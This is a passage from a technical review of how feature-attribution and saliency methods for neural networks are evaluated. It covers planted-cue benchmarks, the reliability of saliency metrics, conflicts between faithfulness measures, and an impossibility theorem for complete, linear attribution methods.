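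The benchmark is useful for finding programming errors and methods that fail on simple behaviour. Lee and colleagues discovered a discrepancy in how a popular library implements an attribution method. They acknowledge that artificial data simplifies real situations, and a method that handles each behaviour separately may still fail when a large network combines them.

### Whether planted cues are too easy

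Planted cues may be easier to find than natural ones, because a token that occurs nowhere else and always decides the label is an unusually clear signal. Natural cues are often less reliable and mixed with other evidence.

Some natural shortcuts are almost as simple. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". But this shortcut depends on several words in the right order, and a method's success at finding single-token shortcuts did not reliably predict its success with two-token ones. On long reviews, the precision of gradient times input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 with a single-token shortcut to 0.35 when the shortcut token also needed a context.

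Zhou and colleagues varied the visibility of the alterations, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP gave more credit to larger watermarks, but the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. They also raised r to make the original pictures partly informative. Shapley values for a network's accuracy average over the orders in which the two sources of information could be added. If the network is almost always right, these values assign the alteration at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% at r = 0.8. The credit SHAP gave to watermarks declined as expected when r rose, but many other results fell outside the permitted range.

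The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt a pass than a failure. Finding a cue this clear is an easy test, so a method that fails it is unlikely to be dependable for subtler cues in the same kind of model. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers train a similar one that must use a known cue and check that the planned method highlights it. This trial is more informative when the planted cue resembles the fault the developer fears.

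### How consistent the scores are

Without a known answer, researchers can still check whether a test gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check their own tests. They treated each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as an examiner that ranks the saliency methods, and asked how well the examiners agreed. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha,

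α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0.

The study used one network, four saliency methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha for any test was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Without the edge detector, alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. The method with the best average score therefore could not be relied on to score best on a new image.

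A sound test can still produce low agreement, because one method might describe the network better on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of ships. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the model, the method and the test are hard to separate, and that their results show only that such tests can be unreliable. High agreement wouldn't prove that a test is valid, since a test that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

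Comparing two deletion orders gives stronger evidence of a problem. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, either gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement value. When they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input did worst. The edge detector ignores the network, but it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information.

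A second reason for the reversal is that SHAP and gradient times input give negative as well as positive scores, so this order begins with the evidence against the prediction. Deleting that evidence should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images confidence already exceeded 0.99 and could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, these methods beat a random order.

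The two AOPC scores were also positively correlated across images, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.77 depending on the saliency method. If both tests measured faithfulness, the correlation should be negative, because a higher score is better in one order and a lower score is better in the other. The correlations are probably positive because the network's confidence on some images falls whichever pixels the tester deletes, which raises both scores. Rescaling each score to the range possible for that image, as Edin and colleagues do for text, should reduce this effect.

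### Three measures with three different winners

Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, checks whether a map's scores predict the effects of changing the input:

infidelity = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i and I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The sum is the fall in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

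Infidelity can conflict with comprehensiveness and sufficiency when either of two features is enough for a model's prediction. Suppose a classifier is 0.90 confident that a review is positive when the review contains both "good" and "great", 0.95 confident when it contains only one of them, and 0.10 confident when it contains neither. The infidelity test deletes one of the two words, chosen at random. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a map highlights the words with positive scores.

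| Map | "good" | "great" | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| All credit to one word | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Equal split | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Each map does best on a different measure. Leave-one-out exactly predicts the effect of deleting each word alone, but highlights nothing. The equal split identifies both words that the prediction depends on, while the map with one highlighted word identifies a word that is enough for the prediction by itself. Infidelity also depends on how the test changes the input. If the test deletes both words at once, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0.81, while the other two maps have the best possible score of 0.

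The maps in this example highlight different numbers of words, but in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that the conflict can occur even when maps highlight the same number of features. Their model has four features and outputs 20 on the full input, and each of their three maps highlights two features. The map with an infidelity of 0 has the worst sufficiency (19, against 13 and 14) and the worst comprehensiveness (14, against 15 and 19). Of the other two maps, the one with better sufficiency has worse comprehensiveness.

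### What a map claims about the model

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the definition of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a heatmap can be read in several ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, that those words are enough to support it, or that each score predicts the effect of a change. To test a heatmap, researchers have to choose one of these readings, the altered inputs on which to check it, and a way to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing measures differ only in these choices, and conclude that researchers have to justify the choices by the explanation's intended use.

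Their example is a notice of credit denial. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches factors from the reference values to the applicant's in every possible order, averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default, and reports the factors with the largest averages.

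The choice of reference profile depends partly on the purpose of the notice. An applicant wants to know why the application fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. Official guidance includes a similar comparison as an example. The bank's procedure allows this choice, although its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

The purpose doesn't determine how to treat interacting factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, so each interacting factor gets 2 and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure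 for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero, like "good" and "great". In the original example, comprehensiveness gives a third answer. It favours late payments plus one of the interacting factors, because correcting that pair lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for the two reasons in the notice. Even with a clear legal purpose, the lender still has to decide whether a notice should divide responsibility or point to the most useful correction.

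Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) are harsher, concluding that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The two views explain different results. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree because they test different claims, and improving either one wouldn't remove the conflict. But that doesn't justify a test that ranks an edge detector first. A network may be able to do without areas of uniform colour, but an edge detector ignores the network and can't distinguish one network from another, so the test is a poor way to choose an explanation.

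### A limit on what some maps can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions the scores themselves are not enough, however one tests them. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness, which here uses the model's average output over a set of replacement values:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the replacement values.

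A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. For example, does raising the feature raise the output or lower it? The theorem makes two assumptions:

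- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the replacement values lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour in question, it includes every model that behaves that way within the range and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition.

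Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all models in which the output rises, that the user correctly answers "rises" from the map. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models in which it falls, that the user correctly answers "falls". Then, for any way of reading the map,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user's sensitivity and specificity can sum to at most 1, so a user with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1. Someone who ignored the map and tossed a coin would already reach this limit, with 0.5 on each.

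Two models with one feature show why. Let the feature be 1 and its replacement value 0. One model computes f(z) = z. The other computes 1.5z up to z = 0.8 and 2 − z after that. Both output 0 at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1, so by completeness the score is 1 for both. But near z = 1, raising the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The user sees the same score for both models, so must answer "rises" with the same probability p. The specificity is then at most p and the sensitivity at most 1 − p. Linearity extends this to inputs with many features, because we can choose models in which the other features have no effect on the output.

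The theorem doesn't require a complicated model, as the example with two straight pieces shows, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising because a linear summary can't capture a highly nonlinear model. The paper also proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions of correlated features. The theorem concerns only complete and linear methods, and particular questions about the model, so Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

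The theorem is also a worst-case result, so the maps could still be informative about the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each prediction was about a single pixel.

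### Questions that escape the theorem

If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The gradient also correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes in any model that is differentiable at the given input. In the example with two models, the gradient is 1 for one and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. Integrated gradients can't, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves between the replacement value and the input. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

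The theorem as stated covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend it to features with more than a few distinct values. In a deletion test, a word has only two states, present and absent, so the theorem doesn't directly rule out using a saliency map to predict the effect of deleting a word, though redundant words separately limit such predictions.

Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by testing it directly. To find out how the output behaves near x, they can compute f(x′) for inputs x′ near x. If two models behave differently in the relevant range, their outputs must differ somewhere in it, even if their maps are identical.

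Suppose a developer wants to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 when a feature rises by up to 0.05, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in that range, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. Each random query then has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting a change, so 11 queries will detect one with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91%. If the feature has no effect in that range, no query will show a change.

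The number of model runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a joint effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That number grows exponentially with the number of features, so this brute-force test is practical only for a specific question about a few features.
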